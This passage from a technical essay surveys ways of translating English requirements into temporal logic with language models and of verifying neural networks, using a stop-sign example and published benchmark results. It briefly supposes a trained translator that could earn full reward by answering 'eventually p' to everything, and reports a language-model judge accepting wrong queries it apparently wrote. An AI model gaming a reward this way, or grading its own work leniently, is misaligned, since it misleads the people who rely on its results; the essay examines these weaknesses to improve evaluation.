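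FRET specifies the timing and scope of the stop-sign requirement without defining `sign`. Ogma and Copilot can produce a monitor that raises an alarm 0.2 seconds after `sign` becomes true if the car has not slowed down, but another program has to supply the value of `sign`.

### Translating free English: DeepSTL

Training a neural network to translate requirements takes many pairs of sentences and formulas, and companies rarely publish theirs. For *DeepSTL* (2021), He, Bartocci and colleagues generated the pairs instead. They studied more than 130 published specifications in signal temporal logic to see which patterns engineers use, then wrote a program that produced random formulas of those kinds with English versions of each. The program produced 120,000 pairs, and they kept 12,000 of them for testing.

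Their best network scored 98.7% on the synthetic test sentences and 71.2% on 14 real requirements from the literature. They chose real requirements that were clearly worded and matched the patterns in the training data, so ordinary requirements would probably be harder.

He and colleagues compared each output with the reference symbol by symbol, so neither number is the percentage of correct formulas. If the reference is "always ( x > 0 )" and the network produces "always ( y > 0 )", five of the six symbols match and the formula scores 83%, though it constrains the wrong signal. Replacing ">" with "<" would also score 83% but reverse the requirement. One of the weaker networks in the study did mistranslate "greater than" this way.

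Later work on the same task stresses that a small error can change a formula's meaning. *ReasonSTL* (2026) gives an example in which altitude must exceed 3,048 and speed must reach 102.89 within 1,800 time units. These are 10,000 feet, 200 knots and half an hour, converted to metres, metres per second and seconds. If a translator misses one conversion, the formula is still readable but contains the wrong number.

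### Translation with language models in 2026

Language models can attempt to translate English requirements into logic without special training. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six off-the-shelf models two worked examples each and asked them to translate 15 requirements from real documents. Each model made five independent attempts at each requirement, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% of its formulas correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 81%. GPT 5-mini came last with 63%. Models released since then may well do better.

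The length of a requirement was a poor guide to its difficulty. One with several stopping conditions, which Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard, came out right every time. The worst results came from a requirement that allows manual override except under two named conditions, where only 17% of the formulas were correct. A typical wrong answer was:

always ((`automatic` and not `condition_1` and not `condition_2`) → at the next step `override_permitted`)

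This formula covers the cases in which override is allowed. When either named condition applies, the left-hand side is false, so the implication is trivially true and the system may permit an override that the requirement forbids. A second frequent failure involved a rule that only the person who starts a call may talk while everyone else listens. Many formulas covered the caller but omitted the listeners, or the reverse.

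Some companies cannot send confidential requirements to an outside service. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator for them that uses models small enough to run locally, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The translator first retrieves similar sentences with known formulas and adds them to the prompt. While the model writes, a filter blocks any symbol that would break the logic's grammar. A parser checks the finished formula and returns error messages to the model, and a solver then looks for contradictions between requirements.

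On 70 test sentences, the best version using Qwen2.5-14B produced well-formed formulas 97.1% of the time and formulas with the right meaning 78.6% of the time. The smaller Mistral-7B got the meaning right 7.1% of the time without help and 40.0% with it. Most of the gain in meaning came from the retrieved examples. Without examples, putting the grammar in the prompt and enforcing it with the filter raised Qwen's share of well-formed formulas from 95.7% to 97.1% but lowered its share with the right meaning from 68.5% to 50.0%.

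In a harder public test of 36 sentences, 15 had the same structure as an example in the retrieval collection. The system got 75% of all 36 right with those examples available and 50% without them. A company that reuses the same phrasing could legitimately benefit from this overlap, but 50% is the better estimate for unfamiliar sentences.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) splits the translation into two steps. First, a three-billion-parameter model rewrites the requirement in stilted English that mirrors the formula, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q". A conventional parser then converts this into logic without error, so any mistake must come from the first step. Quansah and Bonnah tested the system on held-out requirements from a collection of 218,871 in 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and finance. It produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only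 27.8% were logically equivalent to the reference.

The model was also rewarded during training for formulas that pass automatic checks. These checks don't test whether a formula matches the requirement, so a model that answered "eventually p" to everything would receive the full reward. The reward still helped in practice, and without this stage only 18.2% of formulas were equivalent to the reference. It probably helped because the model had already learned from more than 180,000 correct translations, and the reward mainly steered it away from malformed answers.

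*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole descriptions of robots at work, such as one that delivers coffee. Its pipeline uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract individual requirements, discard those that the formal model cannot express, and translate the rest into queries for the verification tool UPPAAL. A typical query is for the probability that a robot reaches a place within a time limit, which UPPAAL estimates by simulating many runs.

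Of 72 translated queries, 69 compiled and 56 (77.8%) counted as correct. But the researchers had given the translation stage a correct list of requirements. When the model had to find the requirements itself, it missed 28 of the 71 on the researchers' list, including conditions for detecting failures and preventing infinite loops. It also wrongly discarded three of the 52 that could be verified. If errors in finding, filtering and translating requirements are independent, fewer than half of the verifiable requirements would come through all three stages correctly. A missing requirement is also harder to notice than a wrong one, because it leaves no formula to check.

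| Study | Translator | Test | Well-formed | Right meaning | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | six general models | 15 requirements, five attempts each | almost all | 63% to 83% | people |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with aids | 70 sentences | 97.1% | 78.6% | equivalence to a reference |
| Andresel and colleagues | the same, no overlapping examples | 36 hard sentences | 97.2% | 50.0% | agreement with one expert reading |
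| Quansah and Bonnah | specially trained model | held-out tenth of 218,871 | 93.7% | 27.8% | equivalence to a reference |
| Tagliaferro and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 queries | 95.8% | 77.8% | text match, then a language model |

### Why the scores differ so much

A syntax check gives the highest score because it tests only whether a formula obeys the grammar of the logic. Comparing a formula's text with a reference gives a low score because the same meaning can be written in many ways. For example, "always (`sign` → `decelerate`)" means the same as "never (`sign` and not `decelerate`)". In the UPPAAL study, 34.7% of the queries matched the reference text, less than half the final score.

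Logical equivalence removes this problem. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines two formulas as equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them, and uses the program Spot to check this. Spot can look for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

This test requires both formulas to use the same predicates. If the reference has `sign` and the translation has `stop_sign_visible`, a solver treats them as unrelated. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason for using a language model as the judge instead. Quansah and Bonnah avoid this by giving the translator a list of predicates with their meanings, but then a formula that uses the wrong name counts as an error. General-purpose models often made this mistake on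 their test. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 14.7% even with five examples.

Scoring translations by equivalence to a single reference formula also penalises a translator for choosing a different reasonable reading. Andresel and colleagues discuss the test sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually". The reference formula applies when at least one of a and b is false, while their system's formula applies only when both are. Either reading is defensible. Accepting such alternatives raised the score on the 36 hard sentences from 50.0% to 63.9%. That may be fair to the translator, but a car's software has to implement the reading the writer intended.

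A language model used as a judge can accept queries it should reject. In the UPPAAL study, it accepted 31 queries that did not match the reference text, including all 25 such queries in a factory scenario. The judge was presumably the same model that wrote the queries, since Tagliaferro and colleagues name Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model for all their experiments. They instructed the judge to tolerate small differences in time limits, which would be a mistake for a requirement that begins "as soon as". The judge also accepted queries that check whether a navigation action has finished instead of checking the robot's coordinates. The two checks agree only if the robot is where it should be whenever the action reports success.

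I would therefore put most weight on the 63% to 83% from human judges, while remembering that it rests on 15 requirements.

 

### Errors that automatic checks catch, and errors they miss

Without a reference formula, a solver can still reliably detect whether a formula is contradictory or vacuous. A contradictory formula, such as "always `sign` and eventually not `sign`", is false of every trace, so no system could satisfy it. A vacuous formula, such as "always (`sign` → (`decelerate` or not `decelerate`))", is true of every trace, so it constrains nothing.

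Suppose the translator reverses the implication and produces "always (`decelerate` → `sign`)". This formula forbids the car to brake for anything except a stop sign and allows it to drive past every sign without slowing down. Checking the formula alone cannot expose the error, because the formula is neither contradictory nor vacuous and would be a correct translation of some other sentence.

In Quansah and Bonnah's test, the parser and solver caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas and passed the other 71.6%. Only about a third of the formulas that passed were right, on either of the paper's two slightly different counts of rejected formulas. The researchers examined 100 of the undetected errors. In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, and in 28 the model had used one operator in place of a similar one, such as one version of "until" for another.

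Checking several requirements together catches more problems than checking each one alone. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three sentences: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver found the contradiction. When they reworded the second sentence as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "there is never a request", and the solver reported a contradiction caused by that error. With two other wordings, one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". This made the combined formula satisfiable, so the solver did not detect the real conflict.

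Another check translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) instructs one model to describe exactly what the formula states, without guessing the writer's intention, and a second to compare the objects, spatial relations, timing and negation in the two versions. This could expose the reversed stop-sign formula, since "whenever the car decelerates, a stop sign is in view" is a different requirement. The error in the override formula is harder to catch because its back-translation, that override is permitted when neither condition applies, sounds much like the original, and the reader has to notice that the prohibition is missing.

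### REACT: choosing between readings by example

People who write requirements can often tell whether a particular run of the system is acceptable, even if they can't read the formula. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes a tool, REACT, that relies on this ability. A language model writes several versions of a requirement in restricted English, one for each plausible reading. The tool then finds runs that some versions allow and others forbid, and the user accepts or rejects each run. Each answer eliminates the versions that conflict with it. FRET or a similar program translates the remaining version into logic.

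Suppose the two candidates differ in how they interpret "appears" in the stop-sign requirement. Under A, the car must decelerate the whole time a sign is in view. Under B, it must decelerate only at the moment the sign comes into view. A trace in which the car brakes at once, stops and waits at the sign violates A but satisfies B, so a user who accepts it eliminates A. In a second trace, the car brakes for one step and then drives through the junction. The user rejects this trace, which eliminates B, and the model has to propose another candidate.

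The second trace also separates A from B, because it violates A and satisfies B. But the user's first answer has already eliminated A, so a tool that stops once one candidate is left would never show the second trace and would pass B to FRET. Separating traces expose differences between candidates, so they cannot reveal a mistake that all the candidates share.

Newcomb and Ochoa's results suggest that shared mistakes are common for some requirements. On the override requirement, four of the six models failed in all five attempts, so a list of candidates from any one of them would not have included a correct translation. REACT prompts its model to list different readings, which may work better than repeated attempts, but nobody has shown that it does. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu present REACT as a research idea, illustrated with a NASA rover, and report no evaluation.

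The nearest evidence comes from nl2spec, a 2023 interactive translator that shows users which phrase produced each part of the formula and lets them correct the parts. According to figures that Andresel and colleagues reproduce, user corrections raised its score on the 36 hard sentences from 58.3% to 86.1% with the model Codex, and from 47.2% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5. Human correction can therefore help substantially, although correcting phrases is a different task from judging traces.

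### Is a learned translation auditable?

Gordon and Matskevich object to learned translation because a language model that turns a sentence into a formula leaves no inspectable record of why each word received its meaning. Better scores would not remove this objection. By comparison, proving a theorem in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, produces a record that anyone can inspect. If a language model misunderstands one word, nobody can correct that word and be sure that the rest of the translation stays the same. Gordon and Matskevich also argued in 2023 that language models struggle with even simple logic. That argument is less convincing now, but their objection about records does not depend on it.

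Their alternative is a grammar inside the proof assistant Lean. A dictionary gives each word a grammatical type and a formal meaning, and a few rules combine neighbouring words. For "four is even", it works like this:

1. "Four" is a noun phrase that means the number 4, and "even" is an adjective that means a property of numbers.
2. "Is" needs an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left, and it applies the property to the thing.
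3. "Is" combines with "even" to form a phrase that still needs a noun phrase on its left.
4. "Four" fills that place, and the sentence means even(4).

Lean keeps the whole derivation, so a reviewer can see which dictionary entry supplied each meaning and which rule joined each pair of phrases. Correcting a wrong entry affects only sentences that use the word in that way.

Gordon and Matskevich tried the method on ten specifications from a textbook on verified algorithms. The book gave English versions of seven. Four of these worked as written, and three needed rewording. For example, "insertion maintains sortedness" became "insertion of any natural maintains sortedness". All ten produced formulas equivalent to the book's, although for one the researchers had to supply two dictionary entries by hand because Lean failed to find them. Most took between one and eight seconds. The researchers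 left out another sentence, "multisets in a nested union can be swapped", because they thought most readers would not understand it.

The main burden is that somebody has to write a dictionary entry for every word. Lean rejects a sentence that contains an unknown word or construction. The record doesn't guarantee that the entries are right. If somebody defines "monotone" as a property that every function has, Lean will accept the definition, and only a person who reads the entry will notice the mistake. Some sentences also have two valid derivations. "Every child ate a pizza" could mean one pizza each or a single shared one, so the program has to choose one reading or report both.

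Checking a learned translation depends on human reviewers. A small program can verify a proof whoever wrote it, but no program can do the same for a translation, because the writer's intention is not available in a form that a machine can compare with the formula. Solvers catch contradictions, but most wrong formulas pass. Quansah and Bonnah call their system's output a proposal for later review, taking the position that a formula's origin does not matter if somebody checks it independently. None of these studies measured how many wrong formulas an ordinary engineer would catch.

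REACT's design answers part of the objection. A person approves a sentence in restricted English, and a conventional program translates it into a formula, so that translation can be inspected. The language model's reasons for suggesting the sentence then matter less, because a person has to approve it. But the design depends on that person understanding the sentence, and the PENG example shows that a person can approve a sentence while misunderstanding it.

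Gordon and Matskevich's dictionary can define "even" because the word has a mathematical definition, but nobody can write such an entry by hand for "stop sign", so the stop-sign requirement still lacks grounding.

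## Can a neural network stand in for the specification?

Xie and colleagues fill the gap left by the undefined predicate `sign` with a trained network, which they call a specification network. Let *f* be the network that drives the car. It takes a camera image and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. Let *g* be a second network, trained only to output "yes" if an image contains a stop sign and "no" if it doesn't. The stop-sign requirement becomes:

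for every image *x*, if *g*(*x*) = yes, then *f*(*x*) = decelerate.

This statement has an exact meaning because *f* and *g* are both fixed calculations on numbers, so a verifier can try to prove it. A proof would show that *f* commands braking whenever *g* detects a sign. That is weaker than showing that the car brakes for stop signs, and how much weaker depends on how often *g* misses one. The statement also leaves out time, because it replaces "as soon as" with "in response to the same image".

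### The assertion language

Xie and colleagues write such properties in a language they call NESAL, modelled on a notation that programmers have used since 1969 to state what a piece of code must do. Each property has three parts:

| Part | Stop-sign example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | *x*₁ = *x*₂ | both networks receive the same image |
| Network assignments | *y*₁ ← *f*(*x*₁) and *y*₂ ← *g*(*x*₂) | *y*₁ is the driving command and *y*₂ is the detector's answer |
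| Postcondition | *y*₂ = yes → *y*₁ = decelerate | if the detector finds a sign, the command is to brake |

The property holds if the postcondition is true for all inputs that satisfy the precondition. A property can use several specification networks, or the same network twice. Robustness, for example, needs two copies of *f*. The precondition limits the distance between two images, and the postcondition requires *f* to give the same output for both.

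### Turning two networks into one search

To check a property, the verifier translates both networks into constraints and searches for a counterexample:

1. It introduces a variable for the output of every neuron. For the most common kind of neuron, the constraint is that the output equals the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.
2. It combines the constraints for all neurons in *f* and *g*. Any set of values that satisfies them describes what the two networks compute on some pair of inputs.
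3. It adds the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition. For the stop sign, these are *x*₁ = *x*₂, *y*₂ = yes and *y*₁ ≠ decelerate.
4. It asks a constraint solver whether all of this can be true at once. If it can, the solver's values for the input neurons form an image in which *g* detects a sign and *f* does not brake. If it can't, the property holds for every image.

Suppose an image is a single number *x* between 0 and 1 that measures redness. Let *g* output "yes" if 2*x* − 1 is greater than 0.4, and let *f* brake if *x* − 0.2 is at least 0.3. A counterexample is an image for which *g* outputs "yes" and *f* does not brake. It would need *x* to be above 0.7 and below 0.5, so none exists and the property is proved. If *f* brakes only when *x* − 0.2 is at least 0.6, the solver can return *x* = 0.75 as a counterexample.

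Theorem 1 in the paper misprints "unsatisfiable" as "satisfiable". The property holds for *f* if and only if the negated formula is unsatisfiable, as the paper's background section correctly states.

Xie and colleagues built a prototype by extending Marabou, an existing verifier, without substantially changing its core. (Cordeiro and colleagues list the language as having no implementation, which seems to be an oversight.) At the time, the standard format for verification queries could refer to only one network. The version released in 2026 allows several, so a property that links *f* and *g* no longer needs a special input language.

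### What the 2022 experiment proved

Xie and colleagues tested the prototype on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on the first ten of the 43 classes in GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset. They checked three kinds of property and repeated the checks with five sets of networks, for a total of 2,200 tasks. Each task had a time limit of half an hour on a laptop processor.

| Property | Tasks | Digits | Traffic signs |
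|---|---|---|---|
| If *g* recognises class *c*, *f* outputs *c* | 100 | 28 × 28 pixels: counterexamples, one timeout | 16 × 16 pixels: all proved |
| If *g* finds the image familiar and *f* outputs *c*, *f* is confident | 2,000 | 14 × 14 pixels: counterexamples | 16 × 16 pixels: counterexamples |
| *f* and *g* give nearly the same outputs | 100 | 28 × 28 pixels: counterexamples | 16 × 16 pixels: counterexamples |

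The property in the first row is the closest to the stop-sign requirement, although *f* only classifies the sign and does not drive. If the tasks use the dataset's standard numbering, the stop sign is class 14 and falls outside the ten classes tested. All the proofs were of this property, and they cover 50 of the 2,200 tasks. The networks were tiny; in these 50 tasks, *f* had 36 hidden neurons and *g* had 15.

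Xie and colleagues attribute the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the images. Another possible explanation is that *g* never outputs "yes", which would make the property trivially true whatever *f* outputs. They don't report the accuracy of the specification networks, so the results don't rule this out. Two easy checks would have helped: using the solver to search for an input on which *g* outputs "yes", and measuring how many real signs *g* recognises.

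The many counterexamples are less damaging than they look, because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties. The experiment shows that a solver can handle two networks in one formula, but not that the method works for a network that could drive a car.

### How far verifiers scale now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2022. The tool α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude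 Code.

These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks closest to the problem of a car with a camera, with the aircraft networks ACAS Xu for comparison:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs covered by each task | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | one photograph, with one to all 150,528 pixel values altered | 18 | 0 | 0 |
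| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | one photograph, with every pixel altered | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | one small picture, with every pixel altered by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table had 18 proofs out of 18, while no tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundred times smaller. Two of those three networks classify more than 95% of German signs correctly, so good accuracy did not make them robust. They also use an unusual design that rounds most weights to +1 or −1. For the vision transformers, another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties. That figure needs some caution, because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest, and the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose tools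 that claim false proofs.

A verifier's wrong answers are a problem for anyone who wants to use its proofs as evidence. The judges marked one of the winner's answers as incorrect, along with 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. Until then, the verifier is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold.

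Most of the contest's image tasks still concern small changes to a single picture, whereas the stop-sign property covers every possible image. Tools can sometimes cover a whole input space when a network has few inputs. In one benchmark, tools must determine whether a safety condition for a controller holds in every state of the system. The winner settled all 12 tasks, but those networks have only two to six inputs.

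It is also possible to prove a network correct on every input in a domain when its task has an exact definition. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks from rules in plain English, without training. They certified 12 of 15 networks on every input in a stated domain. One of the certified networks checks the final digit of card numbers, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ possible numbers. Such a proof needs an exact rule to compare the network with, and no such rule exists for recognizing stop signs.

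### What a proof buys

Suppose a verifier has proved the stop-sign property for every image. Consider the images that a car's camera records on real roads, and call an image a failure if it contains a stop sign and *f* does not command braking. The proof limits how common failures can be:

1. Take any failure. If *g* had output "yes" for that image, *f* would have commanded braking, because the proof covers every image.
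2. So *g* must have output "no", even though the image contains a sign. Every failure of *f* is therefore also a miss by *g*.
3. It follows that P(sign present and *f* does not brake) ≤ P(sign present and *g* misses it).

If we divide both sides by the probability that a sign is present, we find that the share of images with signs for which *f* fails to brake is at most the miss rate of *g*.

Suppose *g* misses 0.5% of stop signs. Out of 10,000 images that contain a stop sign, *g* detects the sign in 9,950. The proof guarantees that *f* commands braking for all of those, but guarantees nothing about the other 50. If *f* brakes for 30 of the 50, it fails on 20, but the proof guarantees only that it fails on at most 50.

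Testers have to measure the 0.5% by running *g* on images of real stop signs, because the verifier cannot supply it. *g* therefore needs the statistical testing that *f* would have needed. If *g* made no mistakes on 598 independent images with signs, the testers could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 0.5%. But if they had shown *f* the same images and it had braked for all of them, they would have the same bound on its failure rate without specification networks or proofs.

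The proof therefore saves no testing for a single version of a single driving network, but it becomes useful when *f* changes. A manufacturer that retrains *f* every few months could test *g* thoroughly once, then prove the property again for each new version. Several manufacturers could share the cost of testing one *g*. The proof also doesn't depend on how common different kinds of image are. If the car moves to a snowier region, testers need only measure how often *g* misses signs there, and the same theorem gives the new bound for *f*.

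The bound applies to single images, but a safety claim would cover a car's whole approach to a junction. A car that fails to brake in response to one image may brake in response to the next, a twentieth of a second later, and do no harm. But if *g* misses a sign because a branch covers it, *g* will probably miss the sign in many images in a row.

### Shared blind spots

If neither network has learned to recognise a sign half covered in snow, *g* outputs "no", the property holds trivially and the car drives on. To avoid such systematic errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data from *f*, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. They also suggest that researchers and companies could share specification networks publicly, and that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks.

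This advice is sensible, but it can't make the two networks' failures independent. Once the proof succeeds, *f* can fail to brake only for signs that *g* misses, because any other failure would be a counterexample. The miss-rate bound holds even when the networks share failures, because it already allows for the worst case, in which *f* fails on every sign that *g* misses.

They can, however, lead people to put the wrong miss rate into it. If the images used to test *g* come from the same sunny region as its training images, the measured miss rate might be 0.5% when the true rate in winter is 10%, and the proof would not reveal the error. Separate training data help only if they make *g* better at detecting signs, and the test data matter at least as much. A similar problem arises when one learned component monitors another.

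A regulator's reference network could have a far larger and more varied test set than any one company could afford. But it would also give every manufacturer a reason to train its driving network to match the reference, so cars from different companies might all miss the same signs.

### False alarms

The detector *g* can also output "yes" when there is no sign, perhaps for a red advertisement. If *f* correctly ignores the advertisement, the solver reports a counterexample, and one such image anywhere in the input space is enough to make the proof fail. A person can see from the counterexample that *g* is wrong, which is useful for debugging, but completing the proof still requires changing *g*, changing *f* or narrowing the precondition.

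Changing *f* so that it brakes for the advertisement would be a bad repair. If the property holds for every image, *f* must brake for each of *g*'s false alarms, so:

P(no sign and *f* brakes) ≥ P(no sign and *g* outputs "yes").

Suppose *g* raises a false alarm on 0.1% of images without a sign, and the camera records 20 images a second. The driving network would then command needless braking about once every 50 seconds on average, though the false alarms would probably come in bursts.

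Engineers can instead make *g* output "yes" only when it is very confident. This removes false alarms, but *g* then misses more signs. If the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 3%, the property becomes easier to prove, but the bound on *f*'s failures is six times weaker. A useful specification network needs few misses and few false alarms, so it has to be a very good stop-sign detector, and a company that had one would presumably want to put it in the car. The proposal makes most sense if *g* is too large or slow to run on board, but then *g* is also harder to verify.

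### Images that no camera would record

There are about 10⁶¹⁶ possible 16 × 16 images with 256 shades of grey, and nearly all of them are noise. A proof that covers them all is stronger than necessary, and a meaningless image can block it by serving as a counterexample. When Xie and colleagues used the original Marabou to check whether digit classifiers were always confident, the counterexamples often looked like random noise, and none looked close to a real digit.

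They therefore restrict the property with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on digits usually rebuilds digits well and other images badly. If *a*(*x*) is the rebuilt image and *P* is the original property, the new property is:

if the distance between *x* and *a*(*x*) is at most ε, then *P* holds for *x*.

The solver still found counterexamples under this restriction, but the two that Xie and colleagues show look much more like digits, which makes them more useful to an engineer who wants to know what is wrong with the network.

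The autoencoder is another learned part of the specification, and it makes mistakes of its own. If it rebuilds a snow-covered stop sign badly, the restricted property doesn't apply to that image, and *f* may do anything. The bound needs an extra term:

P(sign and *f* does not brake) ≤ P(sign and *g* misses it) + P(sign and the autoencoder rejects the image).

If *g* misses 0.5% of signs and the autoencoder rejects 2% of images with signs, *f* may fail on up to 2.5% of images with signs. Raising ε makes the autoencoder reject fewer of these images but accept more meaningless ones.

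Other ways of limiting the inputs face the same trade-off. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the regions verifiers can cover around known images are usually too small to include new test images. They describe familiar inputs by which neurons in the network are active, instead of by pixel values. On MNIST, patterns of this kind covered a large region of the input space and included 84% of the data. A guarantee limited to those patterns would not apply to the other 16%. (Specifications based on a pretrained model's embeddings, the vectors by which it represents images, also avoid pixels.)

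### Properties stated over generated images

An image generator, *D*, is another way to avoid meaningless images. It takes a few numbers *z*, such as the distance to an obstacle and the brightness of the scene, and produces a picture. Engineers can connect it to the driving network *f* and verify the combination *f*(*D*(*z*)) for a range of values of *z*. The verifier then searches over a few numbers instead of thousands of pixel values.

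Two benchmarks in the 2026 contest work this way. In one, a generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from it. The task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The winning tool proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. In the other, a generator supplies camera images to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and the task is to prove that the network's commands stay close to those of a simpler model. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The winning tool proved 59 of 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other.

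Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the idea to steering in the CARLA simulator. They trained an autoencoder to compress each 80 × 64 picture of the road into eight numbers and rebuild the picture from them. They then took the pictures that go with one kind of steering, such as a right turn, and drew a region around their points in the eight-dimensional space. The property to verify is that the controller steers right for every picture generated from the right-turn region.

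They checked two controllers against five properties, two about the direction of steering and three about its range. All ten checks succeeded, each in under a second. With changes in brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. Four of the five failures concerned the property that steering stays between 0.1 and 0.4.

The value of these results depends on what determines whether a picture calls for a right turn. In part of the paper, the labels come from the simulator's autopilot, so the property is a real test of the controller. But one of the definitions groups pictures by the controller's own output. If the controller then wrongly steers right at a left-hand bend, the picture goes into the right-turn region and the mistake counts as correct. The method also assumes that the controller reacts almost identically to an original picture and its rebuilt version. Parameshwaran and Wang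 aim for a difference of about 1%.

A single picture can't show whether a car stops in time. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, verify the whole loop from camera to brakes by replacing the camera with a generator. In their CARLA example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its requirement, in signal temporal logic, is:

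always (distance ≥ 0) and, at the end, distance ≤ 3.5.

The car must never hit the vehicle and must finish close behind it. The verifier starts with a range of distances and speeds and computes bounds on the pixels the generator could produce. It uses these to bound the braking command, then computes the range of distances and speeds a tenth of a second later. It repeats this for 20 steps and checks the formula against the resulting ranges.

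Such ranges tend to grow at every step until they are too wide to prove anything. Earlier generators made this worse by taking random numbers as input to vary the pictures, because the verifier had to allow for every value of those numbers. Geng, Li and colleagues removed the random inputs, so each physical state gives exactly one picture. Across four control tasks, the verifier's bounds on how well the system meets its requirement became 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

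The proof applies only to a car that sees generated pictures. In the braking task, the car's simulated path with the generator differed from its path with the original CARLA images by an average of 4.45% of the range of distances and speeds. In the other three tasks, the difference was below 1%. A car that stops just short of the obstacle in the proof might therefore touch it when using the original camera, which is itself simulated. The generator also produces only one picture per state, which leaves out variation that matters on a road. At 20 metres from a stop sign, the picture also depends on the sun, the rain and the branches.

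For the stop-sign requirement, a generator could replace *g*, because a requirement over scenes with a sign in view needs no detector. False alarms would then no longer matter. Someone would have to measure how many real signs look unlike anything the generator can produce, rather than how many signs *g* misses. This may be harder, because a photograph never matches a generated picture exactly. The proof would have to cover small differences from each generated picture, and someone would have to check how many real photographs fall within them.

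The mapping from scenes to pictures can be built from explicit geometric transformations instead of learned. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) do this in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* and prove that their bounds contain every picture the mapping allows. A stop sign suits this approach fairly well because it is flat and has a standard shape, so geometry determines its outline from any distance and angle. The picture also depends on what is behind the sign and on any plants growing in front of it, which geometry alone doesn't determine.

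## Can requirements be written in terms of a pretrained model's representations?

Engineers have to train a specification network for each new predicate, using labelled images of what it describes. A foundation model, already trained on broad data, might spare them this work. It turns each image into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and images with similar content tend to have nearby embeddings. The predicate `sign` could then mean that the embedding of the current camera image is close to that of the caption "a stop sign", or to those of a few reference photographs.

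A predicate of this kind has an exact definition and takes little compute to evaluate. Researchers have to measure whether it is true when a stop sign is actually in view, and the measurements so far come from small experiments, mostly with robot arms.

### Closeness to a caption

CLIP, the best-known model for comparing images with text, has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training pushes the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Every embedding has length 1, so the similarity of an image *x* and a caption *c* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

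similarity(*x*, *c*) = *i*(*x*) · *t*(*c*)

Here *i* is the image encoder, *t* is the text encoder, and the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, an image encoded as (0.6, 0.8) and a caption encoded as (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. If the threshold is 0.4, the predicate is true of this image. Engineers can define other predicates by writing other captions.

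### The NASA rover and the traffic cone

Mavridou and colleagues use this idea in SemaLens, the part of their proposal that deals with images. Their example is a requirement for an experimental NASA rover: once it is navigating a designated path, it must keep moving and complete the segment by reaching the traffic cone. They explain the intended meaning, which a user would confirm with REACT, as follows: whenever the rover is on the path, it will at some point reach the cone. In symbols, that is:

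always (`on_path` → eventually `cone_encounter`)

A program converts the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads one time step at a time and always has exactly one next state. Two states are enough for this formula. The automaton starts in "settled", where no obligation is outstanding and the verdict is true. In "waiting", the rover must still visit the cone and the verdict is false.

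| Current state | `cone_encounter` is true | only `on_path` is true | neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| settled | settled | waiting | settled |
| waiting | settled | waiting | waiting |

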